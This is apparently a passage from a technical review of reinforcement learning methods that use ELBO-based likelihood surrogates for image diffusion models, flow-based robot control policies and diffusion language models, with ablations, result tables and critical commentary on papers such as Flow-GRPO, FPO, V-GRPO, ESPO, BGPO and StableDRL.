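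An ablation on GenEval tested how much subtracting the loser's error harms training. Training only on winners scored 0.72. Subtracting a tenth of the loser's error, with no sigmoid and no reference model, raised the score to 0.77. Subtracting the full error lowered the score to 0.70 and cut ImageReward from 1.03 to −0.28. FlowCPO's positive term at full weight scored 0.84 with an ImageReward of 1.01, but at a weight of 10, training diverged whether the term was positive or negative.

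## Using the bound in online reinforcement learning of image models and control policies

Online reinforcement learning trains the policy on outputs it has just produced, which avoids unfamiliar pairs. It uses the ELBO to compute the importance ratio instead of the preference score.

### One round of training

For an image model, a round starts with a prompt and a group of images, for instance 24, that the policy generates for it. A reward model scores the images, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline for the advantages. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO on which much of this work builds, also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. The training loop then adds noise to each finished image and measures how well the old policy and the current one remove it. With $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_\pi(x)$ for the weighted denoising error, averaged over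 a few draws, the estimated importance ratio is

$$\hat{\rho}_\theta(x) = \exp\big(\hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\pi_\theta}(x) - \hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}(x)\big) = \exp\big(\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}(x) - \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\pi_\theta}(x)\big).$$

As in Diffusion-DPO, the ELBO's constant cancels and both policies are evaluated on the same noisy copies. The update uses the resulting estimate in place of the exact likelihood ratio, usually with PPO's clipping.

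Suppose an image has a positive advantage, and one update lowers its denoising error from 1.250 to 1.240. The ratio is $e^{0.010} = 1.010$, so the algorithm treats the image as 1% more probable than before. This increase exceeds the clipping range of 0.006 used in one of the experiments below, so the image contributes no further gradient until the next round.

The calculation does not depend on how the policy made the image, so the training loop can use a fast deterministic sampler and keep only the final image.

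### Trajectory likelihoods

Flow-GRPO, which brought GRPO to flow-matching image models in 2025, uses the trajectory likelihood instead. This requires a sampler that adds Gaussian noise at every step, and the ratio for a whole path is

$$\rho_{\text{path}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}.$$

A deterministic sampler cannot provide this ratio, because each of its steps has only one possible outcome. The training loop must also store every intermediate state. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (McAllister, Ge and colleagues, 2025) adds that treating each of 10 to 50 denoising steps as a separate decision makes it harder to tell which steps led to the reward.

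Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* that the probability of one path is not the probability of the finished output. In training, the trajectory likelihood still gives the correct gradient on average, with extra noise from the choice of path, because a path the policy has just sampled is a fair draw from the true posterior over paths. The ELBO's gradient is not correct on average, because its paths come from the forward process. *OGPO* (2026), which keeps the path ratio for control policies, criticizes the ELBO-based ratio for weakening the connection to the denoising process that produced the actions.

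Flow-GRPO is not exact in practice either. According to *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it replaces the product of the step ratios with their sum and clips each ratio separately. The sum and the product have the same gradient only while the policy still equals the old policy.

### Separating the loss, the estimate and the sampler

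Papers usually pair the two approaches with different losses and samplers, so comparing results across papers reveals little about the effect of the likelihood estimate. Choi and colleagues (ICML 2026) set out to vary the likelihood estimate, loss and sampler separately. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the GenEval score as the only reward, generating 24 images for each of 48 prompts per round.

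Choi and colleagues compare four losses. The plain policy-gradient loss (EPG) multiplies the gradient of the log-likelihood by the importance ratio and the advantage, with a KL penalty towards the reference model but no clipping. PEPG adds a penalty for moving away from the old policy. PAR fits the logarithm of the importance ratio to the advantage by least squares. GRPO keeps its clipping and division by the standard deviation. They prove that EPG, PEPG and PAR share the same ideal solution, the tilted reference model from the derivation of DPO.

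| Loss | Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Trajectory | Stochastic | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.83 |
| EPG | Trajectory | Stochastic, with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 | 1.15 |
| EPG | ELBO | Stochastic | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.75 |
| EPG | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.77 | 1.19 |
| PEPG | ELBO | Stochastic | 0.96 | 23.25 | 1.35 |
| PEPG | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.85 | 1.26 |
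| PAR | ELBO | Stochastic | 0.94 | 22.79 | 1.16 |
| PAR | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.97 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.94 | 22.45 | 1.03 |

The choice of loss makes little difference when training uses the ELBO and the deterministic sampler. Over three runs, PEPG averaged 0.95 and PAR 0.96, with standard deviations of at most 0.01. Clipping brought no advantage here, although practitioners often treat it as essential.

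The table gives weaker support to the paper's main claim, that the ELBO is the dominant factor in performance. The trajectory likelihood appears with only one loss. With that loss and the same stochastic sampler, it scored slightly higher than the ELBO, 0.92 to 0.90, and the ELBO run was the only one that needed gradient clipping to stay stable. Switching to the deterministic sampler raised the ELBO's score to 0.96, but that run also took two gradient steps per round instead of one. PEPG took two steps with both samplers and reached the same final GenEval score with each, though the stochastic sampler did better on PickScore and ImageReward.

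The differences in training time are much larger. Flow-GRPO took 423 GPU hours to reach a GenEval score of 0.95. ELBO-based training was 1.24 times as fast with the stochastic sampler and 4.68 times as fast with the deterministic one, or roughly 341 and 90 hours. Switching from the stochastic to the deterministic sampler therefore made training 3.8 times as fast, about what one would expect from generating an image in 10 steps instead of 40.

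The ELBO itself may contribute more than the factor of 1.24. Flow-GRPO used 10 stochastic steps with guidance, which doubles the network evaluations to 20 per image. The ELBO runs with 40 steps used twice as many evaluations per image but still finished sooner, and they needed far fewer rounds, 360 compared with 4,100 for Flow-GRPO. However, these runs differ in loss and guidance as well as in the likelihood estimate. The 1.24 figure presumably can't come from the plain loss, since the run combining that loss with the ELBO and the stochastic sampler ended at 0.90.

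A trajectory-based run with the plain loss took 750 hours, averaged over three repetitions. Choi and colleagues list this as the time to reach 0.95, although the same table gives the run's score as 0.93. It took about eight times as long as the ELBO run with the deterministic sampler, but the two runs differ in both the estimate and the sampler. The experiments make a good case for ELBO-based training as a whole. Much of its speed comes from the sampler it permits, which takes less compute, and it is still unclear how much comes from a better gradient.

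The headline improvement is also overstated. The abstract reports a rise in GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.95, but 0.24 is the untrained model's score without guidance. According to the appendix, GenEval evaluations used guidance, and the untrained model scores 0.63 with guidance. The improvement from 0.63 to 0.95 is still large, and it carries over to new prompts. On object classes and counts absent from training, the ELBO-trained model scored 0.93, Flow-GRPO 0.90 and the untrained model 0.64. The same method raised the score of another image model, FLUX.1-dev, from 0.66 to 0.93.

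### The weighting that is closest to a likelihood

All the ELBO runs in the table use what Choi and colleagues call adaptive weighting. Let $e$ be the error in the predicted velocity and $d$ the number of coordinates. The surrogate for the negative log-likelihood at noise level $t$ is

$$\ell_{\text{adaptive}} = \frac{t\,d\,\|e\|_2^2}{\mathrm{sg}\big(\|e\|_1\big)},$$

where sg means that the gradient treats the denominator as a constant. This is not an ELBO, even of noised data, because the weight depends on the size of the error as well as on the noise level. Its value and its gradient do not even belong to the same function. If every coordinate has the same error, the value grows in proportion to that error, while the gradient is twice the slope of the value.

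In an ablation using PEPG and the deterministic sampler, Choi and colleagues compared the adaptive weighting with two others, trying each with a single noise level and with an average over all levels. Simple weighting puts a constant weight on the velocity error. "Path-KL" weighting, $(1-t)/t$, is the likelihood weighting, and the only one of the three that gives an ELBO of the image itself. The simple and adaptive weightings trained stably and performed well, but path-KL weighting was unstable with both a single noise level and the average.

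One plausible cause of the instability is that the likelihood weighting heavily favors low noise levels. On an evenly spaced grid of ten noise levels from 0.1 to 1, it puts 47% of its weight on the cleanest level and 21% on the next. The update then depends mostly on how well the model predicts faint noise in an almost finished image. The randomness from sampling a single noise level can't be the full explanation, because averaging over all levels did not remove the instability. Smaller learning rates or tighter limits on each update might have removed it, but the ablation did not include them.

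The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "the importance of likelihood estimation", which this result makes hard to defend. If the method succeeded because it estimated likelihoods accurately, the weighting that bounds the image's log-likelihood should have done best, or at least have worked. The successful versions all lower the denoising error on well-rewarded images and raise it on poorly rewarded ones, without much emphasis on nearly clean images. "Reward-weighted denoising" would be a more accurate name. However, the ablation does not show that exact likelihoods would perform badly, since an estimate of the right quantity can still fail because it is noisy or badly scaled.

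### What a falling ratio means

Control policies were an early testing ground for the ELBO-based ratio. Here the policy is a small flow model that receives an observation, such as the joint positions of a simulated robot, and generates an action. McAllister and colleagues call their algorithm flow policy optimisation (FPO). Since each ELBO is a log-likelihood minus a gap, their ratio factors exactly into

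$$\rho_{\mathrm{FPO}}(x) = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}} \times \underbrace{\exp\big(G_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}(x) - G_{\pi_\theta}(x)\big)}_{\text{change in the gap}}.$$

They conclude that maximising this ratio helps both by making the action more likely and by narrowing the gap. This is broadly right when the advantage is positive, although a higher ratio guarantees only that at least one of these has happened.

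When the advantage is negative, the update minimises the ratio instead, so it rewards a wider gap. This is the same sign problem as before, except that the gap now enters through an exponential. If the ratio falls from 1 to 0.8, the action may have become 20% less likely with no change in the gap. Its probability may also be unchanged while the gap has grown by 0.22, or the action may even have become 10% more likely while the gap has grown by 0.32. The objective improves by the same amount in all three cases. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe this failure in *DiPOD* as the model "cheating" on actions with negative advantage.

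PPO's clipping limits how much the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood can widen within a round, because a poor action stops contributing a gradient once its ratio falls below the clipping range. But each round resets the old policy to the current one, which returns the ratio to 1. The gap can therefore widen a little in every round without any single ratio looking abnormal.

McAllister and colleagues touch on the issue in their appendix. They suggest that advantages should remain positive, because they act as weights on a flow-matching loss, and they argue that adding a constant to all advantages does not affect the policy gradient. That holds for exact log-likelihoods, whose gradient averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. For ELBOs the average is

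$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \mathcal{B}_{\pi_\theta}(x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta G_{\pi_\theta}(x)\big],$$

so adding a positive constant pushes the policy to narrow the gap on its own outputs.

Jiang and colleagues use this effect as a remedy. They add the ELBO of freshly generated outputs to the training objective and report steadier training on control tasks and language models. On the first update, this is the same as adding a constant to every advantage. The size of the constant probably matters. In the SPG experiments, accuracy on Countdown was poor when all advantages were raised until none was negative.

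### Results on control tasks

McAllister and colleagues trained policies from scratch on ten simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. Diffusion policy policy optimisation (DPPO) is the most relevant comparison because it trains the same kind of policy with trajectory likelihoods.

| Method | Average reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian policy with PPO | 667.8 | 66.0 |
| DPPO | 652.5 | 83.7 |
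| FPO, 8 noise draws per action | 759.3 | 45.3 |
| FPO, 4 noise draws | 731.2 | 58.2 |
| FPO, 1 noise draw | 691.6 | 50.3 |
| FPO, velocity error in place of noise error | 664.6 | 48.5 |

FPO beat both alternatives on eight of the ten tasks. With instructions for every joint of a simulated humanoid, it completed 96.4% of motions, slightly fewer than a Gaussian policy's 98.7%. With instructions only for the pelvis, it completed 54.3%, compared with 29.8% for the Gaussian policy. That gap probably reflects the flow policy's ability to represent several good actions at once, and it does not test the likelihood estimate.

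More noise draws helped, as they did for LLaDA 1.5. A ratio computed from few draws is too high on average, because the exponential is convex. McAllister and colleagues argue that the gradient still points in the right direction on average. This is true for the first update of a round, when every ratio equals 1. In later updates, the gradient from each draw is weighted by that draw's ratio. If the errors at two noise levels have moved by 0.2 in opposite directions, the weights are 1.22 and 0.82, and the average no longer points along the gradient of the ELBO.

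FPO became unreliable on harder tasks. Yi and colleagues, a group that includes three of the FPO researchers, tried 27 combinations of settings on four simulated walking robots and could not make it stable. Their revised method, FPO++, computes and clips a separate ratio for each noise draw instead of one ratio for their average. It also treats actions with negative advantage differently, replacing PPO's clipped term by

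$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho - 1)^2.$$

When the advantage is negative, this expression is highest at $\rho = 1 - \varepsilon$. Once the ratio falls below that point, PPO stops lowering it, whereas the new term raises it back toward that point. Yi and colleagues explain that the term discourages both sharp falls in an action's likelihood and sharp increases in the gap.

With both changes, all four robots learned to walk, and policies trained this way also worked on two physical humanoids. Removing either change lowered the average return substantially. This fits the concern about widening gaps but doesn't confirm it, because the same term also keeps the policy's actions varied, and Yi and colleagues show that ordinary clipping lets this variety collapse.

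In fine-tuning robot arms, by contrast, ordinary clipping worked better than the new term, so Yi and colleagues switched the term off. They then trained a policy on one lifting task from random initial weights, rewarding only success. The success rate was 0.73 with ordinary clipping and 0.07 with the new term, apparently because the new term kept the policy too close to its random starting point. When a policy rarely succeeds, training has to remove most of its behavior, and a limit on negative updates prevents that.

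On five manipulation tasks, with training that started from human demonstrations, FPO++ learned faster than two versions of DPPO and reached consistently high success rates. Plain FPO also did well on the simpler tasks. Yi and colleagues attribute DPPO's weaker results to the many extra decisions that the denoising steps introduce. FPO++ did better here even though its ratio over finished actions is biased, while DPPO's ratio over denoising paths gives the correct gradient on average.

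### Making the surrogate stable for images

McAllister and colleagues also tried FPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the compressibility of the image as the reward, but report a negative result. To find the cause, they set every advantage to 1 so that the reward had no effect, and the images still deteriorated. The images became blurry at a guidance scale of 2 and oversaturated at 4, and both runs diverged after a few hundred rounds.

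If the likelihoods were exact and the samples came from the policy itself, equal advantages would give an average update of zero. The steady drift therefore shows that the surrogate did not match the distribution that generated the images. Guidance is a likely cause of this sampler mismatch, because it produces images from a sharper distribution than the one the denoising error describes. Later work supports this explanation, as Choi and colleagues generate their ELBO-based training images without guidance.

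Wang, Mao and Yeung-Levy (2026), in *V-GRPO*, found that dropping guidance was not sufficient. They put the ELBO-based ratio directly into GRPO and trained FLUX.1-dev, which needs no separate guidance, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Both runs were severely unstable. The denoising error varies strongly with the noise level, and images with larger errors also produced larger gradients. An image could thus have a large influence on the update because of an unlucky noise draw rather than its reward. They use three remedies:

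- All images for a prompt share the same noise levels and noise. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so any part of the gradient that the images have in common cancels.
- The noise levels come from equal intervals, one from each, so that every estimate covers the full range.
- The error is that of the predicted clean image, divided by its own average size.

Together, these changes reduced the relative spread of the surrogate from 0.230 to 0.128, and its average spread within a group from 0.170 to 0.038. On FLUX.1-dev, removing either the shared noise or the even coverage of noise levels made training unstable again, while removing the division reduced performance only slightly. Training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 still worked with any one of the changes removed. FLUX.1-dev also required four noise draws per image, since training did not converge with two, and eight brought little further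 gain. Choi and colleagues needed only one draw on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which may be easier to train.

Wang and colleagues also limit the size of the updates. On FLUX.1-dev they clip the ratio to within 0.006 or 0.01 of 1, a far narrower range than the 0.05 that worked well for FPO. A KL penalty towards the old policy did not prevent spikes in the loss on this model, but it helped Stable Diffusion 3.5 retain earlier skills during a final stage of training on text rendering. The GenEval score after that stage was 0.91 with the penalty and 0.87 with clipping. With only one update per round, the ratio equals 1 and neither method has an effect, so Wang and colleagues compress extreme advantages instead.

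After 300 rounds on FLUX.1-dev, V-GRPO scored higher than the strongest trajectory-based method, MixGRPO, on all four training rewards. ImageReward rose from 1.088 to 1.731 with V-GRPO and to 1.629 with MixGRPO. The gap on HPSv2.1 was much smaller, with V-GRPO at 0.372 and MixGRPO at 0.367. V-GRPO's average reward after 150 rounds exceeded MixGRPO's after 300, which is the basis for the claim that it trains twice as fast.

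These scores measure how well each method optimises its rewards, and no human raters checked whether the images improved as much. As in MixGRPO, the original model carried out the last fifth of the denoising steps during evaluation to reduce reward hacking, so the scores do not describe the trained model alone. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, V-GRPO trained on GenEval alone matched Flow-GRPO's score of 0.97 with 600 updates instead of about 4,000, but its score on ImageReward, which was not a training reward, was 0.35, compared with 0.74 for Flow-GRPO.

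### Which noise levels to trust

Wang et al. and Choi et al. arrived at the same surrogate. On a straight path, the error in the predicted clean image is $t$ times the velocity error, and dividing the square of the clean-image error by that error's average size gives the adaptive formula above. Wang et al. also tried the same division with velocity and noise errors. The next table lists the factor by which each variant multiplies the squared velocity error, leaving out the division by the error's average size.

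| Surrogate | $t=0.1$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.9$ | Outcome on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood weighting | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | Unstable |
| Noise error, divided by its size | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Collapsed |
| Velocity error, constant weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stable |
| Velocity error, divided by its size | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stable, slightly slower |
| Clean-image error, divided by its size | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Stable in both papers |

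The variants that emphasise nearly clean images failed, and the others worked. This comparison is suggestive at best because it combines two models and two training set-ups, but it agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that Diffusion-DPO improves with a larger multiplier at high noise. One possible reason is that the error on a nearly clean image depends mostly on fine detail, which has little to do with whether the image contains the requested objects.

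For control policies, by contrast, FPO scored higher with the noise error (759.3) than with the velocity error (664.6). McAllister and colleagues suspect that the noise error is easier to clip consistently because it does not depend on the scale of the actions. On a straight path, however, a constant weight on the noise error does not give a likelihood bound. The version that gave the main results in all three papers was therefore not a true ELBO of the output.

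### AWM and DiffusionNFT

Two methods from 2025 also train on finished images. One, advantage weighted matching (AWM), is close to V-GRPO. Choi and colleagues describe it as GRPO with a constant weight on the velocity error and a single noise draw. In their comparison, AWM scored 0.89 on GenEval and 0.80 on text accuracy, while their own method scored 0.96 and 0.94. AWM's lower score is not good evidence against constant weights, because they ran it without guidance for 200 rounds with one update each, while their method had 360 rounds with two updates each on GenEval. Simple weighting also did well in their own ablation.

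DiffusionNFT contrasts a positive and a negative version of the policy through the ordinary denoising loss, without importance ratios or likelihood estimates. This requires a second set of model weights. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, it reached 0.95 on GenEval but took about twice the GPU time of their method. Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on several rewards in stages and matched DiffusionNFT's average score with 580 updates instead of about 1,700, although DiffusionNFT stayed ahead on GenEval, 0.94 to 0.91. DiffusionNFT thus comes close to the best ELBO-based methods without estimating likelihoods, which is further reason to think that much of their success comes from using the denoising loss on finished images and from the fast samplers this allows.

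## Using the bound in online reinforcement learning of diffusion language models

Most online reinforcement learning of diffusion language models uses rewards that a program can check. The program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, runs tests on generated code, or verifies a completed Sudoku. These experiments do not use human preferences, but they still test the ELBO as a stand-in for the log-likelihood, because the importance ratio depends on the same log-likelihoods as the preference score. A checkable reward is also harder to exploit than a reward model, so when accuracy collapses during training, the update is a more likely cause than the reward.

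### From one forward pass to the full bound

The cheapest estimate of a response's likelihood takes one pass of the network. In *d1* (2025), the training loop masks the whole response and a random part of the prompt, then adds up the log-probabilities that the network gives to the response's tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(x \mid c) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid c'),$$

where $c'$ is the partly masked prompt. No term in this sum depends on the other tokens of the response, so the estimate misses correlations between positions, as *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) points out.

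Suppose a model answers a question with "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half. With both tokens masked, it gives each word a probability of 0.5 at each position. The single-pass estimate is therefore 0.25 for "yes yes", which is too low, and also 0.25 for "yes no", which the model never generates. The ELBO gives the correct 0.5 for "yes yes" because it also scores each token with the other one visible.

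UniGRPO, another method from 2025, gives the network this context but splits the ELBO into one term per token:

$$\mathcal{B}^i_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,z}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbf{1}(i\text{ masked})\,\log p_\theta(x^i \mid z)\Big].$$

The exponential of the change in each term then replaces that token's importance ratio in GRPO. UniGRPO itself omits the factor $1/t$, so heavily masked copies count for more. Each masked copy requires one pass, and there are usually a handful of copies.

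Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, object that only the sum of these terms is a bound. For the earlier two-token text, the terms are −0.399 and −0.805, which add up to the ELBO of −1.204. Exponentiating the left token's term gives 0.67. The model gives that token a probability of 0.9 when revealing it first and 0.5 when revealing it second, so 0.67 is the geometric mean of the two and not the token's probability under either order.

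At the first update of a round, splitting the ELBO doesn't change the gradient, because every ratio is 1 and the gradients of the terms sum to the gradient of the whole ELBO. In later updates the ratios differ from one another, and they are noisy. With a single draw at $t = 0.1$, a hidden token's change in log-probability is multiplied by ten, while a visible token's ratio stays at exactly 1.

Ou and colleagues keep the ELBO whole in their own method, ESPO, and treat the entire response as one action. They found the plain ratio unusable, because the difference between two ELBOs grows with the length of the response. They therefore divide it by the number of tokens:

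$$\rho_{\mathrm{ESPO}}(x) = \exp\Big(\frac{\mathcal{B}_{\pi_\theta}(x) - \mathcal{B}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}(x)}{L}\Big).$$

If each of 256 tokens contributes an increase of 0.02, the plain ratio is 167 and the divided one is 1.02. The division stabilises training, but a response that has become 167 times as probable now counts for only 2% more, so the ratio barely corrects for outdated samples. The clipping rule can still use the ratio to determine when to stop an update. That may be enough, since *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports that in common set-ups for language models the correction is unnecessary and the stability comes from clipping.

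The KL penalty towards the reference model raises a similar problem. A popular estimate of the divergence contains the exponential of an ELBO difference, and the model failed to learn Sudoku with it. When the estimate was the plain difference of ELBOs, reward rose for a while and then fell to zero. Half the squared difference worked. The plain difference probably failed because of the sign problem, since the policy can reduce a penalty on the ELBO by widening the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood.

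ESPO uses two draws per response, each with a pair of complementary masks, and takes eight updates from every batch. Extra draws are relatively cheap in online training because generation dominates the cost. For a model with $N$ parameters and sequences of $D$ tokens, Ou and colleagues estimate the computation per response as

$$2ND\,(K + 6\mu M),$$

with $K$ sampling steps, $\mu$ updates and $M$ draws. With 256 steps and eight updates, going from one draw to four adds 47%. The measured time for 100 training steps rose from 5.6 to 9.1 hours. In DPO, which generates nothing during training, four draws take about four times as long as one. More draws clearly sped up learning on Sudoku but made little difference on Countdown.

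### Fixed masking levels and constant memory

Random masking levels contribute much of the noise in an ELBO estimate. GDPO, short for group diffusion policy optimisation, uses a few fixed levels instead, known in numerical integration as quadrature points. In general form, such an estimate is

$$\mathcal{B}_\pi(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,\ell\big(z^{(j)}, t_j\big),$$

where the levels $t_j$ and weights $w_j$ are fixed, only the masks $z^{(j)}$ are random, and $\ell$ is the scaled sum of log-probabilities inside the ELBO. With one mask per level, the cost is $m$ passes.

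The two-token text has only two levels. Two copies at random levels give a variance of 0.251, while one copy at each level gives 0.120 because choosing the level no longer adds noise. A response of 256 tokens has 256 possible numbers of masked tokens, and a few fixed levels cannot represent all of them exactly. This leaves a systematic error that drawing more masks at the same levels doesn't reduce.

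Memory is another obstacle to accurate estimates. As with averaging inside the sigmoid, a straightforward implementation has to keep the intermediate results of every masked copy. On Nvidia H800 GPUs, this limited Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models*, to four copies per response, or two for programming tasks. Their method, BGPO, replaces the objective with a sum that has a separate term for each copy. Let $d_j$ be the change in $\ell$ on copy $j$ from the old policy to the current one. The term for that copy is

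$$g_j = \begin{cases}\dfrac{A}{n}\,(1 + d_j) & \text{if } A \ge 0,\\[2mm] \dfrac{A}{n}\,e^{d_j} & \text{if } A < 0.\end{cases}$$

In both cases the sum is a lower bound on $A$ times the exponential of the average, by $e^u \ge 1 + u$ in the first and Jensen's inequality in the second. For two copies with changes of 0.6 and −0.2, the original objective is 1.221 and the lower bound is 1.200 when the advantage is 1. When the advantage is −1, they are −1.221 and −1.320. Training can finish with one copy before starting the next, so memory use stays constant as the number of copies rises to 16, or 32 for Sudoku. Computing time still grows with the number of copies, although Lin and colleagues report only a marginal increase in the time per training step.

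If training takes a single update from each batch, every $d_j$ is zero, and the bound has the same value and gradient as the original objective. An ordinary policy gradient, which multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the ELBO, is already a sum over copies and gives the same update in this case. The bound therefore matters only for later updates on the same batch. In those updates, it drops the importance correction for good responses, whose copies all have a weight of 1, and keeps an unclipped exponential for poor ones.

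Lin and colleagues also write that the bias relative to the log-likelihood becomes negligible with enough samples, but more samples reduce only the noise in the estimate, not its bias.

### What the ELBO gains over a single pass

The improvement over d1 is sometimes enormous. Ou and colleagues trained LLaDA and Dream, a seven-billion-parameter diffusion language model, and averaged accuracy over three response lengths:

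| | LLaDA | with d1 | with ESPO | Dream | with d1 | with ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| MATH | 37.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Countdown | 18.7 | 33.9 | 81.0 | 11.2 | 30.8 | 66.8 |
| Sudoku | 15.7 | 22.2 | 86.0 | 8.5 | 61.7 | 71.8 |

The gains are largest on the two puzzles, where a single pass that ignores correlations should do worst because every part of an answer has to fit the others. On mathematics the gains are a few points at most.

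ESPO differs from d1 in more than its likelihood estimate, so Ou and colleagues also tested the single pass and the ELBO on Sudoku, each with token-level and sequence-level ratios. With the single pass, the model failed to learn effectively under either kind of ratio. With the ELBO, it improved at first and then collapsed under token-level ratios, but kept improving under sequence-level ratios.

Lin and colleagues provide an independent comparison on LLaDA, with their own runs of the single-pass method and of a plain ELBO-based ratio:

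| | Before training | Single pass | ELBO, 2 or 4 copies | BGPO, 16 or 32 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 39.6 | 43.1 | 44.1 | 45.7 |
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| HumanEval | 45.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 47.6 |
| MBPP | 39.1 | 40.3 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| Countdown | 19.5 | 53.1 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| Sudoku | 12.0 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 26.9 |

The large gain on Countdown appears here too, so it is the best evidence that the ELBO is a better guide than the single pass. The gain on Sudoku does not reappear, since all three methods stop near 26%, even though BGPO uses 32 masked copies, many more than ESPO needed to reach 86%. Most of ESPO's success on Sudoku must therefore come from something other than the accuracy of the likelihood estimate.

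Going from a few copies to many raises scores on every benchmark, but by at most 2.8 points. Lin and colleagues tested each model every 20 steps and reported its best checkpoint, which inflates all the scores and makes small differences harder to trust.

### Sampler mismatch

LLaDA usually writes in blocks from left to right, and within a block it reveals the tokens it is most confident about. Tang and colleagues write the probability of a response under such a sampler as

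$$\pi^{\text{sampler}}(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} m(S_k \mid z_k)\prod_{i \in S_k} p(x^i \mid z_k),$$

where $z_k$ is the partly masked response before step $k$, $S_k$ is the set of positions that the sampler reveals, and $m$ is the probability of choosing that set. The responses in a training batch come from this distribution, but the ratio in the objective compares two ELBOs that assume random orders.

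Suppose the sampler always reveals the left token of the two-token text first, so the text has probability 0.9. If an update doubles the probability under the right-first order from 0.1 to 0.2, the ELBO-based ratio rises to 1.41, although the sampler produces the text as often as before. If an update halves the probability under the left-first order, the ratio falls only to 0.71, although the sampler produces the text half as often. An update can also change which positions the sampler reveals first, because the network's confidence determines the order, and the ELBO has no term for this choice.

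Tang and colleagues use "training-inference mismatch" to cover both sampler mismatch and the gap, although either can occur without the other. SPG reduces sampler mismatch by drawing masks that resemble the sampler's intermediate states. But ESPO, which spreads masks over the whole response, scored higher than SPG on Countdown. Large improvements are therefore possible despite sampler mismatch, and how much it hurts performance probably depends on the rest of the method.

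Models that divide text into blocks can use a bound divided into the same blocks, as LLaDA2.0 did for DPO. Tang and colleagues list its successor, LLaDA2.1 (2026), among the systems that use the ELBO as a surrogate likelihood in reinforcement learning.

### How noise can make training collapse

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Tang and colleagues cite on training collapse, applied GRPO to all of LLaDA's weights, and the reward suddenly collapsed after about 300 steps. Earlier work had often trained a small set of added parameters or stopped early.

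Zhong and colleagues blame noise in the ELBO estimates. The ratio is the exponential of the ELBO difference, so an error in the difference multiplies the ratio by a factor, and errors distributed symmetrically around zero produce a strongly skewed distribution of factors. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, half the factors are below 1, but about 6% are above 100 and the average is 90. They observed ratios as large as 100,000.

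PPO's clipping, which GRPO inherits, does not stop all of these outliers. Its objective is the smaller of $\rho A$ and the same product with $\rho$ clipped. With a clipping range of 0.2, a noisy ratio of 100 and an advantage of 1, the two products are 100 and 1.2, so the objective uses the clipped one and the response contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −1, they are −100 and −1.2, so the objective uses the unclipped one and the gradient is a hundred times its normal size. This asymmetry is useful when likelihoods are exact, because a poor response that has become much more probable needs a strong correction, but a noisy ratio can be large even when the response has not become more probable.

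One such update can move the policy far from the one that generated the batch. The two policies' estimates are then less alike, so sharing masks cancels less of their noise, and another extreme ratio becomes more likely. Zhong and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing loop, but their theorem shows only that, under certain conditions, a *lower bound* on the probability of a further spike does not fall after a spike. It does not establish how the probability itself changes.

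Their remedy, StableDRL, clips the ratio whatever the sign of the advantage, and divides by the sum of the clipped ratios $\tilde\rho_j$ instead of the number of responses. With $\nabla\mathcal{B}_j$ for the gradient of the surrogate likelihood of response $j$, the update is

$$\frac{\sum_j \tilde\rho_j\,A_j\,\nabla\mathcal{B}_j}{\sum_j \tilde\rho_j}.$$

This is a weighted average, so it can't be larger than the largest individual contribution. The best clipping range was 5, which allows ratios up to 6. The lower limit of $1-5=-4$ has no effect because the ratio is positive. Training collapsed with ranges of 100 or 1,000. It also failed without the clipping, and it failed more slowly without the division.

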